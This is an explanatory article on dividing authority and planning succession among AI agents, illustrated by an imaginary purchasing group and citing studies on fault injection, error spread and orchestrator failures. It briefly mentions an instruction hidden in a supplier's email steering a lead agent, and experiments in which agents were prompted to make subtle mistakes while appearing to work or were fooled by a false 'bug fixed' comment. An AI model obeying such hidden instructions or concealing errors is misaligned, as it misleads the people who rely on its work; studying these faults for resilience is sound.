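# Dividing authority and planning succession among AI agents to avoid single points of failure

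## What is a single point of failure in a group of AI agents?

A single point of failure is a part of a system whose failure alone stops or corrupts the whole. In many groups of AI agents, it is the one agent that plans the work, assigns it, tracks progress and approves what the others propose to do. If that agent stops, the others wait, and if it makes a mistake, they may act on it. Designers can reduce the danger by dividing the agent's authority among several agents and deciding in advance which agent will replace it.

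An imaginary company has handed its purchasing to a group of agents. A lead agent, running on the strongest model the company can afford, receives requests from staff and assigns the work to three workers. The first finds suppliers, the second checks contracts and the third makes payments. Two deputies, running on weaker and cheaper models, could replace the lead. When a department asks for 400 laptops, the lead has the first worker get quotes, picks one, sends the draft contract to the second, approves the order and tells the third to pay the deposit.

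### Agents, leads and decision rights

An agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools towards a goal over many steps. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) separates agents, which choose their own next step, from workflows, in which a programmer has fixed the sequence of model calls beforehand. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent by four components: a language model that does the reasoning, the tool calls available to the agent, a memory, and a decision function that chooses the next action based on the history of actions and observations. When the history in memory grows longer than the model can take in, the system cuts some of it off.

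The lead agent, which many papers call the orchestrator, plans, assigns work and combines results for the group. According to *InconLens* (2026), groups with a central orchestrator are among the most widely used designs; the orchestrator breaks a request into intermediate goals, gives them to workers, watches progress, and decides whether to continue, change strategy or stop. Kim and colleagues add that the designer must choose whether the orchestrator may override the agents under it. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) compares the role to a central executive and identifies it as the system's bottleneck.

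A decision right, or authority, is the recognised power to make a given kind of decision and have others, or the tools, act on it. The payer may be able to judge whether a laptop order is sensible, but it lacks the authority to approve the order because the company configured the bank connection to release money only on the lead's approval. The purchasing lead holds several decision rights (choosing the supplier, approving the spending, assigning tasks, and cancelling an order), but the technology does not require one agent to hold them all.

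Dependence on the lead can also be a matter of degree. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis and colleagues (2004) place the dependence of one system on another on a scale from complete independence to total dependence, where any failure of the second system causes the first to fail. A system depends totally on its single point of failure. They also define trust as accepted dependence and note that the acceptance may be unthinking. A company accepts dependence on its lead agent in this way if it never asks what happens to open orders when the agent stops.

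### Hierarchy, chain and flat group

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) defines three structures from management science as graphs, with agents as points and lines of communication as arrows. A hierarchy is a tree with one agent at the root. A chain is a single path along which each agent passes its work to the next. In a flat group, every agent exchanges messages with every other.

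| Structure | In the purchasing group | Effect of losing one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | lead → finder, checker, payer | Without the lead, no worker receives tasks. Without a worker, one function stops. |
| Chain | finder → checker → payer | Any loss stops the flow at that link. |
| Flat group | finder ↔ checker ↔ payer ↔ finder | The others can still reach each other, but the lost agent's function may go with it. |

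A chain of agents has no lead, but every agent in it is a single point of failure. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes an example from a user of Flowise, a tool for building agent systems, who reported that a chain stopped at its first agent and never ran the others.

A flat group looks safest in the graph because removing any one agent leaves the rest fully connected. But ten agents in a flat group need 45 links, while a lead with nine workers needs nine. The graph also shows only which agents can talk to each other. If only the agent that makes payments holds the bank credentials, payments stop when it stops, however many other agents it can talk to.

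A component can also be a single point of failure without deciding anything. In one design that Kim and colleagues tested, called "independent", the agents never communicate with each other and send their results to an aggregator, which joins them together without comparing them. The aggregator has no authority over the agents, but if it fails, the group delivers nothing.

Real groups often mix the structures. The purchasing company could let the supplier-finder and the contract-checker message each other directly while leaving the lead in charge, a design that Kim and colleagues call hybrid. If the lead stopped responding, the two workers could perhaps finish a contract already under way, but they still could not get the order approved.

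### Ability, authority and knowledge

A group can depend on its lead because no other member is good enough at the work, because only the lead is allowed to approve something, or because only the lead knows the plan. These dependences on ability, authority and knowledge need different solutions.

Suppose the lead stops after choosing a laptop supplier, and the company immediately replaces it with a fresh copy of the same model. The copy can compare quotes and plan an order as well as the original, so the group no longer depends on the original's abilities. But the payment tool still lists the old lead as the only approver, so it rejects the copy's instructions. The copy also has no record that the supplier agreed to hold its price until Friday, or that the payer has already sent a deposit. Even with the right credentials, it might order the laptops a second time.

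The four-part definition from Kim and colleagues helps explain why. Copying the model duplicates the part that reasons, but not the memory or the tool calls that the company had allowed the old lead to make. Part of the lead's authority also lies outside the agent, in the readiness of the workers and tools to carry out its instructions.

Dependence on knowledge tends to build up unnoticed because it results from dividing work efficiently. Reid and colleagues observe that the agents under an orchestrator generally do not see the full task. A worker that receives only its own piece has less text to read and less to confuse it, but it cannot reconstruct the whole task. In the purchasing group, the deputies are weaker than the lead in all three respects. They are less able by design, and unless the company arranges otherwise, they have neither the lead's permissions nor its plan.

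### Crash, content and Byzantine faults

What a backup can do also depends on how the agent fails. An agent has a crash fault when it stops, stalls or cannot be reached. Avižienis and colleagues use the term "halt" for a failure in which users no longer perceive any activity. In the purchasing group, a crash fault would occur if the company that serves the lead's model had an outage just after the quotes arrived. The checker would wait for a contract that never came, and the quotes would expire before the group bought anything.

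An agent with a content fault keeps working but produces wrong output. For example, the lead might read a request for 400 laptops as 4,000. Every worker then does its job properly, but with the wrong number. The finder collects quotes for 4,000 laptops, the checker confirms that the contract matches the order, and the payer sends a deposit that matches the contract. Reid and colleagues construct a similar case in a supply chain, where a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as 105K and the procurement agent places rush orders for 105,000.

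A Byzantine fault is one in which an agent behaves arbitrarily, for example by telling different agents different things. The name comes from a puzzle about generals, some of them traitors, who must agree by messenger whether to attack. The purchasing lead has such a fault if it tells the checker that the chosen supplier is firm A and tells the payer that it is firm B. Both messages look normal, so another agent would have to compare them to find the problem. The cause might be malicious, such as an instruction hidden in a supplier's email, but it could also be an error in the lead's memory.

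Papers on language-model agents do not use these labels consistently. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) counts any agent that sends unreliable information as Byzantine, whether it is faulty (it follows the rules but makes honest errors) or adversarial (it does not follow the rules). *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) treats wrong but non-malicious answers as crash faults. The 4,000 laptops would therefore be a Byzantine fault in the first paper and a crash fault in the second. *The Six Sigma Agent* relies on this classification to tolerate one bad agent with three agents in total, where the Byzantine assumption would require four. This is a loose use of "crash", because a crashed agent sends nothing, while a mistaken one sends something that others may act on.

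### The arithmetic of availability

Availability is the share of time for which a part works. If a job needs several parts and all of them must work, the availability of the whole is the product

a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ.

If instead any one of n interchangeable parts is enough, the job fails only when all n are down together, and the availability is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

Suppose each agent in the purchasing group is available 99 per cent of the time, which means it is down for between three and four days a year. An order needs the lead and all three workers. Without deputies, the group's availability is 0.99⁴, or about 0.961, so it is at a standstill for some 14 days a year. If the two deputies can stand in for the lead, at least one of the three is available 1 − 0.01³ = 0.999999 of the time, and they are all down together for about half a minute a year. The group's availability improves much less, to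 0.999999 × 0.99³, or about 0.970. It is still at a standstill for about 11 days a year, nearly all of it because the workers have no backup.

The second deputy adds almost nothing in this calculation. If the company retrained it as a spare payer, the group would reach 0.9999² × 0.99², or about 0.980. Giving each of the four roles one spare would raise that to 0.9999⁴, or roughly 0.9996, which means about three and a half hours of standstill a year.

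A large group of agents is not necessarily well protected against failure. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) contrasts agent trees with error-correcting circuits, in which several copies do the same work. The agents under a lead usually do different subtasks, all of which have to succeed, so each new worker lowers the chance that the whole task succeeds. If ten workers with different subtasks are each available 99 per cent of the time and fail independently, all ten are available together only about 90 per cent of the time.

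The formula for interchangeable parts assumes that failures are independent. If the lead and both deputies run on one provider's servers, a single outage removes all three, and the calculated six nines of availability no longer hold. The formula also assumes that a deputy takes over at once and does the job as well as the lead, which the weaker deputies may not. Most importantly, this measure of availability covers only crash faults. A lead that orders 4,000 laptops instead of 400 still counts as fully available, and the deputies can't help until someone notices the error.

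### Agent groups as distributed systems

Most methods for keeping a system running after one part fails come from distributed systems, in which many computers cooperate by sending each other messages. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026), which also tests the comparison in coding experiments, lists four properties that agent groups share with such systems. Each agent works from its own local context and has no automatic view of the whole. Agents coordinate by sending messages. They work at the same time, so one may act on information another has already changed, and any of them may fail. In both kinds of system, a central coordinator makes it easier to keep everyone's information consistent but introduces a bottleneck and a single point of failure.

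Unlike computers in a distributed system, which exchange data in fixed formats, agents write to each other in natural language, which the receiver has to interpret. Mieczkowski and colleagues add that classical models of distributed systems often assume that components fail in well-defined ways, whereas a language model can fail semantically, by producing well-formed output with the wrong meaning.

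In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately lost, delayed or damaged messages between agents in more than 29,000 runs across 100 tasks. Among the 8,335 failed runs with complete detection records, 20.7 per cent failed without any immediate signal that something was wrong. When the fault was that only part of a message's content arrived, the share was 76.2 per cent. Because the researchers injected these faults, the figures do not show how often such failures occur in ordinary use, but they do indicate which faults go undetected. In the purchasing group, a timer will soon reveal that the lead has sent nothing. But if the lead's message to the payer arrives without the sentence "release the deposit only after the contract is signed", the rest still reads as a complete instruction to pay, so the payer may not notice that anything is missing.

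A standard way to back up a program in distributed computing is to run several copies and give them the same inputs in the same order. This works because the program is deterministic, so every copy ends in the same state. Language-model agents usually sample their output at random, and Reid and colleagues note that an agent may respond differently under identical conditions. A deputy that has read every message the lead received may therefore still choose a different supplier. To continue with the lead's order, the deputy needs a record of the lead's decisions as well as its messages.

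## Why do groups of agents come to depend on one, and what happens when it fails?

Groups usually come to depend on one agent through a series of decisions that each make sense, without anyone having to intend the result. A company gives the hardest work to its strongest model. It shows the full task to one agent so that the others have less to read, and it gives the bank credentials to as few agents as possible. Training the agents to work together can shift still more work to one of them.

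### Giving the work to the ablest agent

Some leads get far better results than others from the same workers. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* kept seven workers on GPT-4 and GPT-4o and changed only the lead's model. The group completed 44.1 per cent of 679 tasks under Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7.4 per cent under DeepSeek-R1. The tasks, which included data analysis and report writing, were artificial, with simulated tool outputs. A company that sees a gap like this has good reason to give every order to its best lead, but it then learns little about how well the deputies would do.

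The model with the best general reputation may not be the best lead. GPT-5 completed only 11.7 per cent of the tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is cheaper than Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 43.8 per cent. The researchers suggest that models which reason at length fill their input with their own text and lose track of the workers' reports. When they set GPT-5 to reason less, it used about 69 per cent fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and its share of correct steps rose from 25.1 to 30.2 per cent. In the purchasing group, a cheap deputy might therefore lead almost as well as the expensive model.

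A lead can also misjudge its workers. Reid and colleagues warn that agents struggle to assess each other's competence, partly because a language model's abilities are uneven. A model may solve expert programming problems but fail to make a basic web page. If the lead assigns work based on general impressions of ability, one worker may get tasks that another would do better.

### Knowledge and credentials

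The lead agent accumulates knowledge because workers send their results to it and often to no other agent. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* includes a bug report from a user of Agentscope, a toolkit for building agent groups, who complained that a single agent had to store information from several others and that its input could become excessively long. Reid and colleagues note that agents may forget earlier instructions or lose track of the objective as their input fills up. The lead, as the only agent with a full picture of the task, is therefore at particular risk of losing part of that picture.

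Companies give credentials to few agents for security. Each agent that can move money adds a way to lose it through error or fraud, so the purchasing company has good reason to let only the payer pay and only the lead approve, even though this leaves both without a backup.

Software developers measure this kind of dependence among people by a project's truck factor, the smallest number of people whose sudden loss would stall it. The purchasing group has a truck factor of one, even though three of its agents can do the lead's job to some standard, because the payment tool accepts approvals from only one agent. Counting the agents able to do a job can therefore overstate the truck factor.

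### Training that favours one worker

Developers can train a lead agent by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn high scores. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys this kind of training and describes a failure called "one-dominant-agent collapse", in which the lead learns to send nearly all the work to one sub-agent that is slightly better than the rest. This can happen when the agents share a reward, meaning that each receives the same score for the group's final result.

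A small calculation shows how a slight advantage can have such a large effect. Suppose the purchasing company had two supplier-finders, A and B, and trained the lead to choose between them. Orders turn out well 72 per cent of the time with A and 70 per cent of the time with B. If the lead picks A with probability p, its average score is

J = 0.72p + 0.70(1 − p).

Training does not set p directly. It adjusts a number θ inside the model, which determines the probability through p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The slope of the score with respect to θ is

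dJ/dθ = 0.02 × p(1 − p).

This slope is positive whenever p is between 0 and 1, so training keeps pushing the lead towards A. A smaller gap between the finders would slow the process, but p would still approach 1. The score doesn't reward the lead for keeping B in use as a backup. If the company trains the finders at the same time, A also gets most of the practice, which may widen the gap. If each finder were better at some purchases and the lead could tell which, the lead would score best by using both.

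Zhang cites no experiment for this collapse, so it is unclear how often it happens in practice. Zhang found no general remedy in the survey's collection of 84 works, which runs to 4 May 2026. Designs in which agents debate each other partly avoid the problem by including diversity in the reward.

Training can also concentrate work in the lead agent. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, gave its lead agent an extra reward for running sub-agents in parallel and gradually reduced that reward to zero during training. Zhang explains that as such a reward fades, a lead may stop creating sub-agents and do everything alone, a failure called "serial collapse". Reducing the reward gradually makes this less likely than ending it abruptly.

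### When the agent stops

If the agent that the others rely on stops, perhaps because its developer has withdrawn the model, the others may keep waiting for it. This problem predates language models. In Milind Tambe's work on agent teamwork in the 1990s, simulated helicopters reportedly waited indefinitely after losing the one they relied on. Waiting makes sense when another agent is only slow, so agents need a rule for when to give up.

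A stalled group can also look busy. A user of PraisonAI, another tool for building agent groups, reported in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions* that agents working in parallel kept repeating their tasks while the aggregator, which should have combined their results, never ran. Someone who checked only for activity would have missed the problem.

### How a bad split becomes a plausible result

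A lead that keeps working can do more damage than one that stops. Suppose the engineering department asks the purchasing group for 400 laptops that can run a 3D design program, by 1 September, for at most £400,000. The program needs a separate graphics card. The order could go wrong as follows:

1. The lead divides the request into subtasks. It tells the finder to get quotes for 400 laptops with 16 gigabytes of memory, for delivery by 1 September, and leaves out the design program.
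2. The finder returns three quotes that meet these instructions. The cheapest is £310,000.
3. The checker compares the contract with the quote and finds that the price, quantity and delivery date match.
4. The lead sees that the finder and the checker have finished their work, so it approves the order, and the payer sends the deposit.
5. The lead reports to the department that 400 laptops will arrive on time and £90,000 under budget.

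The laptops arrive on 1 September and cannot run the program. Every worker followed its instructions. The checker could not catch the error because it compared the contract with a quote that contained the same error, and the low price made the order look like a success. Reid and colleagues observe that an agent typically accepts flawed input from another agent without the sanity check that a human colleague might make. Here, such a check would also have required the original request, which only the lead had seen.

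### How often failures start with the lead

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) sort failures in agent groups into 14 kinds across three categories. Their widely used classification is based on more than 200 task runs from seven systems, which they studied with six expert annotators. The shares below are out of all the failures they labelled.

| Category | Share | Kinds of failure |
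|---|---|---|
| Specification | 41.8% | Disobeying the task or role description, repeating steps, losing the conversation history, not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.9% | Restarting the conversation, not asking for clarification, drifting off the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, acting against one's own reasoning |
| Verification | 21.3% | Ending too early, checking too little or not at all, checking wrongly |

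The laptop order could receive a label from each category. The lead departed from the request, it failed to pass on information the finder needed, and no agent checked the result against what the department had asked for. The classification doesn't separate failures by leads from failures by workers, so its percentages don't show how often leads fail.

Such labels also depend heavily on definitions. When three annotators first applied a draft of the classification to five runs, their Cohen's kappa was only 0.24, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement. They rewrote the definitions over three rounds and reached 0.88.

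*Recognize Your Orchestrator* attributed failures to particular agents in four systems that the researchers built for deep research, programming, web browsing and document retrieval, each with GPT-4o as the lead. They reviewed the failures by hand, counting errors in planning or routing work against the lead and errors in using tools against the workers. On average, the lead was responsible for 67.7 per cent of failures. Its share was highest in document retrieval, at 79.0 per cent, where it often could not reconcile conflicting reports from the workers. The workers' share was highest in web browsing, at 36.2 per cent, because of broken image links and unexpected page content. The leads commonly lost track of progress on the task, and then either repeated steps or stopped too early.

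*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined debates between agents on 7,300 tasks, of which 3,543 ended in a wrong answer. A language model labelled what had gone wrong in the 3,211 failures that lasted more than one round. It found "moderator or hierarchy failure" in 1,379 of them (42.9 per cent). Each debate could receive several labels, and two others were more common: sticking to a wrong framing after a correction (62.1 per cent) and agreeing too early (59.6 per cent).

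The figure of 1,379 is not a count of failed leads, because the moderators in this study were often not leads in the usual sense. In a standard debate, the moderator acted only if the agents had not agreed by the final round, and then only picked one of their answers. In the hierarchical runs, a supervisor asked questions, gave guidance and made the final decision when necessary.

Pitre and colleagues also examined 500 successful debates. Moderator or hierarchy failures appeared in 12.0 per cent of these, compared with 42.5 per cent of failed debates on the same six datasets. Part of this gap may come from the labelling. The model that labelled the successes was not told how the debates had ended, while the instructions for labelling the failures were written on the assumption that something had gone wrong. The researchers interpret only the large differences.

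*Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions* collected 22,848 closed issues from 21 open-source projects and used a language model, followed by manual review, to find the 944 bug reports that concerned groups of agents. Orchestration and execution was the largest category, at 22.0 per cent. Within it, 62 reports concerned coordinating agents and passing tasks between them, and 40 concerned steps that ran in the wrong order or not at all. Problems with memory and shared state came second, at 14.7 per cent.

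The study shows where developers run into trouble, but not how often leads fail in use. One CrewAI user found that the manager did not seem to delegate questions to the other agents, which does sound like a failing lead. But many of the 944 issues concern the software around the agents, and 13.2 per cent are requests for new features. Two projects, Adk-python and Agno, account for 268 of the issues, and a single issue may describe a fault that affected one user or thousands.

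### Why blaming the lead does not show that removing it would help

A lead can cause most of a group's failures and still prevent more than it causes. Suppose the purchasing group handles 1,000 orders and 100 of them fail, 68 because of the lead and 32 because of the workers. In another 90 orders, a worker makes a mistake and the lead corrects it. If the company removed the lead and nothing else changed, the lead's 68 failures would disappear, but the 90 mistakes it had corrected would become failures, raising the total from 100 to 122. Another agent would also have to divide up the work and approve the orders, and it would make its own mistakes.

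The 67.7 per cent that *Recognize Your Orchestrator* attributes to the lead may similarly include problems that began with the workers. The paper acknowledges that a lead can absorb many of its workers' errors, and that doing so makes its own job harder. If a lead works around three bad reports and then fails, the lead may get the blame.

Another part of the same paper supports this explanation. At each step, the researchers looked at how the lead spread its choice over the available workers. If pᵢ is the probability that it gives to worker i, its uncertainty is the entropy

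H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

The entropy is zero when the lead is certain which worker should act next. With seven workers it can reach about 2.8 bits, when all of them seem equally suitable. To describe how this uncertainty changes over time, the researchers fitted the curve

H(t) = A e^(−γt) sin(ωt + φ) + β ln(t + 1) + H₀.

The first term represents swings in the lead's uncertainty, which die down as it settles on a plan. The second represents a slow rise in uncertainty as reports accumulate in the lead's input, and H₀ is a constant. When the researchers replaced the workers' reports with clean and correct ones, the size of the swings, A, fell from 3.16 to 0.49, and the strength of the slow rise, β, fell from 0.47 to 0.16. Much of the lead's uncertainty therefore seems to have come from the workers' reports.

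The curve's close fit is weak evidence for the underlying theory, because the curve has six adjustable constants and the researchers fitted it over a window of six steps. The comparison between ordinary and clean reports is more convincing because it changes the lead's input directly.

Researchers can tell whether a lead helps only by comparing the group's results with what would have happened without the lead. Zhang raises the same difficulty for training. If a lead delegates a task and the group succeeds, the record of that run cannot show whether the lead would have succeeded alone.

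Pitre and colleagues came closer to such a comparison by matching debates that used the same questions and differed in only one design feature. Adding a supervisor made the agents switch back and forth between answers less often but did not reduce the overall failure rate. Giving the agents access to relevant documents had a much larger effect, cutting failures from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent on two sets of questions that required combining several facts.

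Cemri and colleagues doubt that better models alone will solve these problems. They compare agent groups with human organisations, where a flawed structure can cause catastrophic failure even when the members are highly capable. In their tests, clearer role descriptions and structural changes improved some results, including a gain of 15.6 per cent for ChatDev, a simulated software company made up of agents. They still considered the results too unreliable and concluded that such groups need a more fundamental redesign.

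## Is a group with a lead agent more fragile than one without?

Whether a group with a lead agent is more fragile depends on which part of the group fails. When Huang and colleagues made one agent faulty, hierarchies lost 5.5 points on a scale of 0 to 100, flat groups 10.5 and chains 23.7. When Zhou and colleagues interfered with messages instead, hierarchies and chains failed about 97 per cent of the tasks they otherwise completed, while the groups the researchers called flat failed 37 to 62 per cent.

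These results conflict less than they seem to. Huang and colleagues tested hierarchies in which the lead agent always worked properly and could correct a faulty worker. In the hierarchies Zhou and colleagues tested, the worker's results had only one route to the lead, and most of the faults affected that route.

### A working lead and a faulty worker

Huang and colleagues tested six existing systems, two for each structure, on programming, arithmetic puzzles, translation and judging chatbot answers. Each run had one faulty agent, and the other agents had no warning. The researchers either rewrote the agent's role description so that it made subtle mistakes while appearing to do its job, or left the agent alone and altered its messages, by default replacing a fifth of the lines or sentences in each message with wrong ones. Hierarchies performed best and chains worst with both methods and on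 both models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, though these models are now old.

In the main experiments, the lead agent was never faulty. In one of the two hierarchies, two agents debated and a judge decided, and the researchers made a debater faulty. In the other, a critic gave the final output, and the faulty agent was a solver. The loss of 5.5 points therefore shows how well a working lead copes with a faulty worker, but not what would happen with a faulty lead.

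The researchers explain that the top agent sees several answers to the same subtask, so it can notice when one looks wrong. The lead in the purchasing group can't compare answers this way because its three workers do different jobs. If the finder misquotes a price, the lead sees only the wrong price. To get the protection found in the experiment, the company would have to pay for a second finder to look for the same laptops.

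The ranking of the structures is more reliable than the size of the gaps between them. Faulty agents did the most damage in programming, where they lowered scores by 22.6 points, compared with 4.7 in translation. The researchers tested both hierarchies on all four kinds of task, but tested one of the chains and one of the flat systems only on programming. This may have made the hierarchies look better, depending on how the researchers averaged the scores. The paper also reports larger losses for hierarchies in its conclusion, of 12.1 and 9.2 per cent for the two methods, without explaining how these relate to the 5.5 per cent in its abstract.

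Some injected errors improved the results. In the debate system, altered messages raised one score by up to 12.1 per cent. An obvious mistake could prompt another agent to ask for a correction, and the faulty agent then sometimes fixed an older mistake too.

A chain can get much of the same protection without a lead. In a three-agent programming chain, a faulty coder cut the score from 76.2 to 43.3. The researchers told every agent to challenge the work it received and added an inspector that reviewed and corrected all messages. The score rose to 75.0, recovering 96.4 per cent of the loss. But every message now passed through the inspector, so the inspector became a new single point of failure.

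*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar result from a fault-injection study called MAS-FIRE. Systems with a closed loop, in which results feed back into earlier steps, neutralised more than 40 per cent of the faults that made a linear pipeline collapse. This supports the view that checking protects a group, whether or not the checking agent is also in charge.

Checking has limits too. Huang and colleagues found that adding a false comment that the bug was already fixed could mislead all six systems into accepting faulty code. In the purchasing group, a finder that adds "price confirmed with supplier" to a wrong quote might similarly get it past the lead.

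### A faulty lead

In a smaller test, Huang and colleagues made task-giving agents faulty, but only in a flat system and a chain. The flat system, Camel, has two agents, a "user" that gives instructions and an assistant that carries them out. Its programming score was 25.3 with a faulty user and 29.3 with a faulty assistant. In MetaGPT, a chain modelled on a software company, the score was 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty coder. These gaps are about seven and eight problems on a test of 164. They suggest that bad instructions do somewhat more harm than bad work, even in groups without a formal lead.

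Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tested the lead of a hierarchy directly. They gave one agent a plausible but outdated notice about a data source's move, then measured how widely the other agents relied on it. They ran the test in LangGraph and CrewAI, two toolkits for building agent groups, with a supervisor over workers in each.

| Where the false notice started | Spread in LangGraph | Spread in CrewAI |
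|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 100% | 100% |
| Worker | 9.7% | 15.9% |

A worker's error could reach the other workers only if the supervisor repeated it, whereas the supervisor's own error went to all of them. In the purchasing group, every worker would follow a lead that misread 400 laptops as 4,000. If only the finder misread the number, the lead could object before the mistake spread. The experiment measured the spread of a false statement, so it does not show how many tasks would have failed.

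Xie and colleagues also built a mathematical model of how errors spread. Let β be the chance that an error passes along one link in one round, and δ the chance that an agent which has accepted the error drops it again. A small error tends to grow when

β × ρ(A) > δ,

where A is the table of links between agents and ρ(A), its spectral radius, measures how strongly those links reinforce one another. For a lead with n − 1 workers and two-way links, ρ is √(n − 1). For a flat group of n agents, it is n − 1. With ten agents, the values are 3 and 9, so an error needs a much higher chance of passing along each link to take hold under a lead than in a flat group.

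In the same model, an error in a flat group contributes equally to early growth wherever it starts. In a group with a lead, an error that starts with the lead contributes √(n − 1) times as much as one that starts with a worker, or three times as much in a group of ten. The measured gaps were larger, at 10.3-fold in LangGraph and 6.3-fold in CrewAI. This may be because workers accept a supervisor's statements more readily than the supervisor accepts theirs, while the model uses the same β for every link.

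A lead's judgement can also drift away from what its workers are doing. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) compared annotator-labelled failures across groups with different structures and found a strong statistical association between structure and kind of failure. In groups built around a central agent, verification problems were prominent, as the standard that agent used to check work gradually diverged from the one its workers followed. In groups that shared a common pool of messages, agents more often drifted off the task or acted against their own reasoning.

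### Errors that reach everyone

Removing the lead gives little protection against an error that reaches every agent from the start. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared six arrangements of agents, including a hierarchy, a chain and a mesh, using three of Alibaba's Qwen models on questions that required combining facts from several documents. An error put into one agent's input lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, while an error put into the input that all the agents shared lowered it by 16 to 27 points.

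The structure still made a difference, but groups without a lead had no advantage. With the oldest of the three models, a shared error cut the accuracy of the mesh from 38 to 8 per cent, while a group whose agents gave each other feedback fell only from 34 to 28 per cent. Using a more capable model did not solve the problem. The largest model had the highest accuracy in every arrangement before the researchers added errors, but its groups still lost 21 to 33 percentage points.

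Xie and colleagues found something similar when they gave their false notice to the first agent in each of six toolkits. In five of them, every agent came to rely on it, even though some of the groups included reviewers. The error moved down the chains one agent at a time, reached all the workers at once after a supervisor accepted it, and spread through the flat groups within three steps. If an employee types the wrong delivery date into a laptop request, the purchasing group will probably work towards that date whether or not it has a lead.

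### A second path for the evidence

Zhou and colleagues used the word "flat" in an unusual way. Their chain ran from a planner to a worker, a verifier and then an agent that made the decision. Their flat group was the same chain with one extra link, which carried the worker's evidence straight to the deciding agent. Their hierarchy had one supervisor and one worker. The experiment therefore compared one path for the evidence with two, and we can conclude little from it about groups of equals.

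The flat group's extra path helped only when a fault struck the worker's finished evidence on its way to the next agent. When the fault blocked that evidence, the flat group's success rate was 66.5 percentage points higher than the chain's and 66.6 points higher than the hierarchy's. When the fault corrupted it, the advantage was 42.3 points over the chain and 41.3 over the hierarchy. When the fault struck earlier, in the request for work or in the information that a tool returned to the worker, the advantage was less than 0.7 points. Both paths depend on the same messages until the worker has produced its evidence.

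The purchasing group could add such a path by having the finder send each quote both to the checker and directly to the lead. The lead would then still get the quote if the checker's copy went missing. The extra path wouldn't help if the lead's request never reached the finder, because the finder would have no quote to send.

A short calculation shows how much this limits the benefit. Suppose that in 5 per cent of orders something goes wrong before the finder has a quote, and that each path independently loses 5 per cent of the quotes it carries. With one path, the lead goes without a quote in

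0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.75 per cent of orders.

With two paths, the figure is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05² ≈ 5.24 per cent.

A third path would bring it down to about 5.01 per cent, and no number of paths could bring it below 5.

The choice of faults explains much of the gap between 97 per cent and 37 to 62 per cent. In the main experiment, five of the six kinds of fault affected the evidence after it was finished, the only stage where a second path could help, and none of them damaged the second path. In a follow-up with 18 runs per condition, the flat group succeeded every time when one path remained intact and failed every time when the fault reached both.

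The measure of success was also strict. For some tasks, a run with a correct final answer still counted as a failure if the answer was not based on the evidence that the worker was supposed to deliver.

Hierarchies and chains can also recover by trying again. In one set of administrative tasks, the worker consulted a website repeatedly, so it could sometimes replace a missing observation. Of 110 such runs on one model, 82 received the information later, and 74 of those succeeded. The 28 that never received it all failed. In a separate test, resending lost messages and ignoring duplicates raised success from 0 to 100 per cent for the faults this method addressed. A hierarchy that asks again when an expected report does not arrive may therefore be much less fragile than the 97 per cent suggests.

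In a matched set of runs, switching to the flat structure, which adds a path, recovered between 19.3 and 27.0 per cent of the failures, while switching to a different model recovered only between 0.2 and 4.5 per cent.

The second path barely reduced silent failures, which give no immediate warning. These occurred in 17.6 per cent of runs in the chain and 16.6 per cent in the flat group. Because the flat group failed less often overall, silent failures made up 51.6 per cent of its failures, compared with 18.6 per cent of the chain's. In another follow-up, every flat run succeeded, but in 97.2 per cent of them an agent had accepted wrong evidence. A company that checked only the final results would not have known that one of its two paths was carrying bad information.

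### Assigning the work or letting agents choose

Agents in a group without a lead can get in each other's way even when all of them work properly. Mieczkowski and colleagues compared teams whose tasks were fixed in advance with teams whose agents chose their own tasks and discussed them with each other. Each team had one to five agents, all running on the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2). The teams built a library of mathematical functions, a set of tools for analysing sales data and a program for drawing graphics. Each project had 20 subtasks with tests that the agents could run.

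| Median result | Tasks assigned in advance | Agents chose tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Speed relative to one agent | 1.36× | 0.88× |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Delay caused by the slowest agent | 2.64 s | 1.42 s |
| Token multiple minus speed-up | 0.02 | 1.17 |

The self-organised teams were typically slower than a single agent. Agents edited the same file at the same time, rewrote files others had finished, or started on a function before the functions it relied on existed. In one run with three agents, all three claimed the same number-formatting task in the first round. One planned to round to two decimal places and another to three.

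Self-organised teams also exchanged more messages and had more rounds in which an agent used tokens without completing anything. One agent reported 13 rounds in a row that it was still blocked and standing by.

Self-organised teams coped better with slow agents. When one agent took a long time, the others could pick up tasks that nobody had started. In teams with fixed assignments, the others had to wait, and they waited longer when subtasks depended on each other. The median delay was 3.91 seconds in projects where half the subtasks formed a chain and 1.73 seconds where nearly all were independent.

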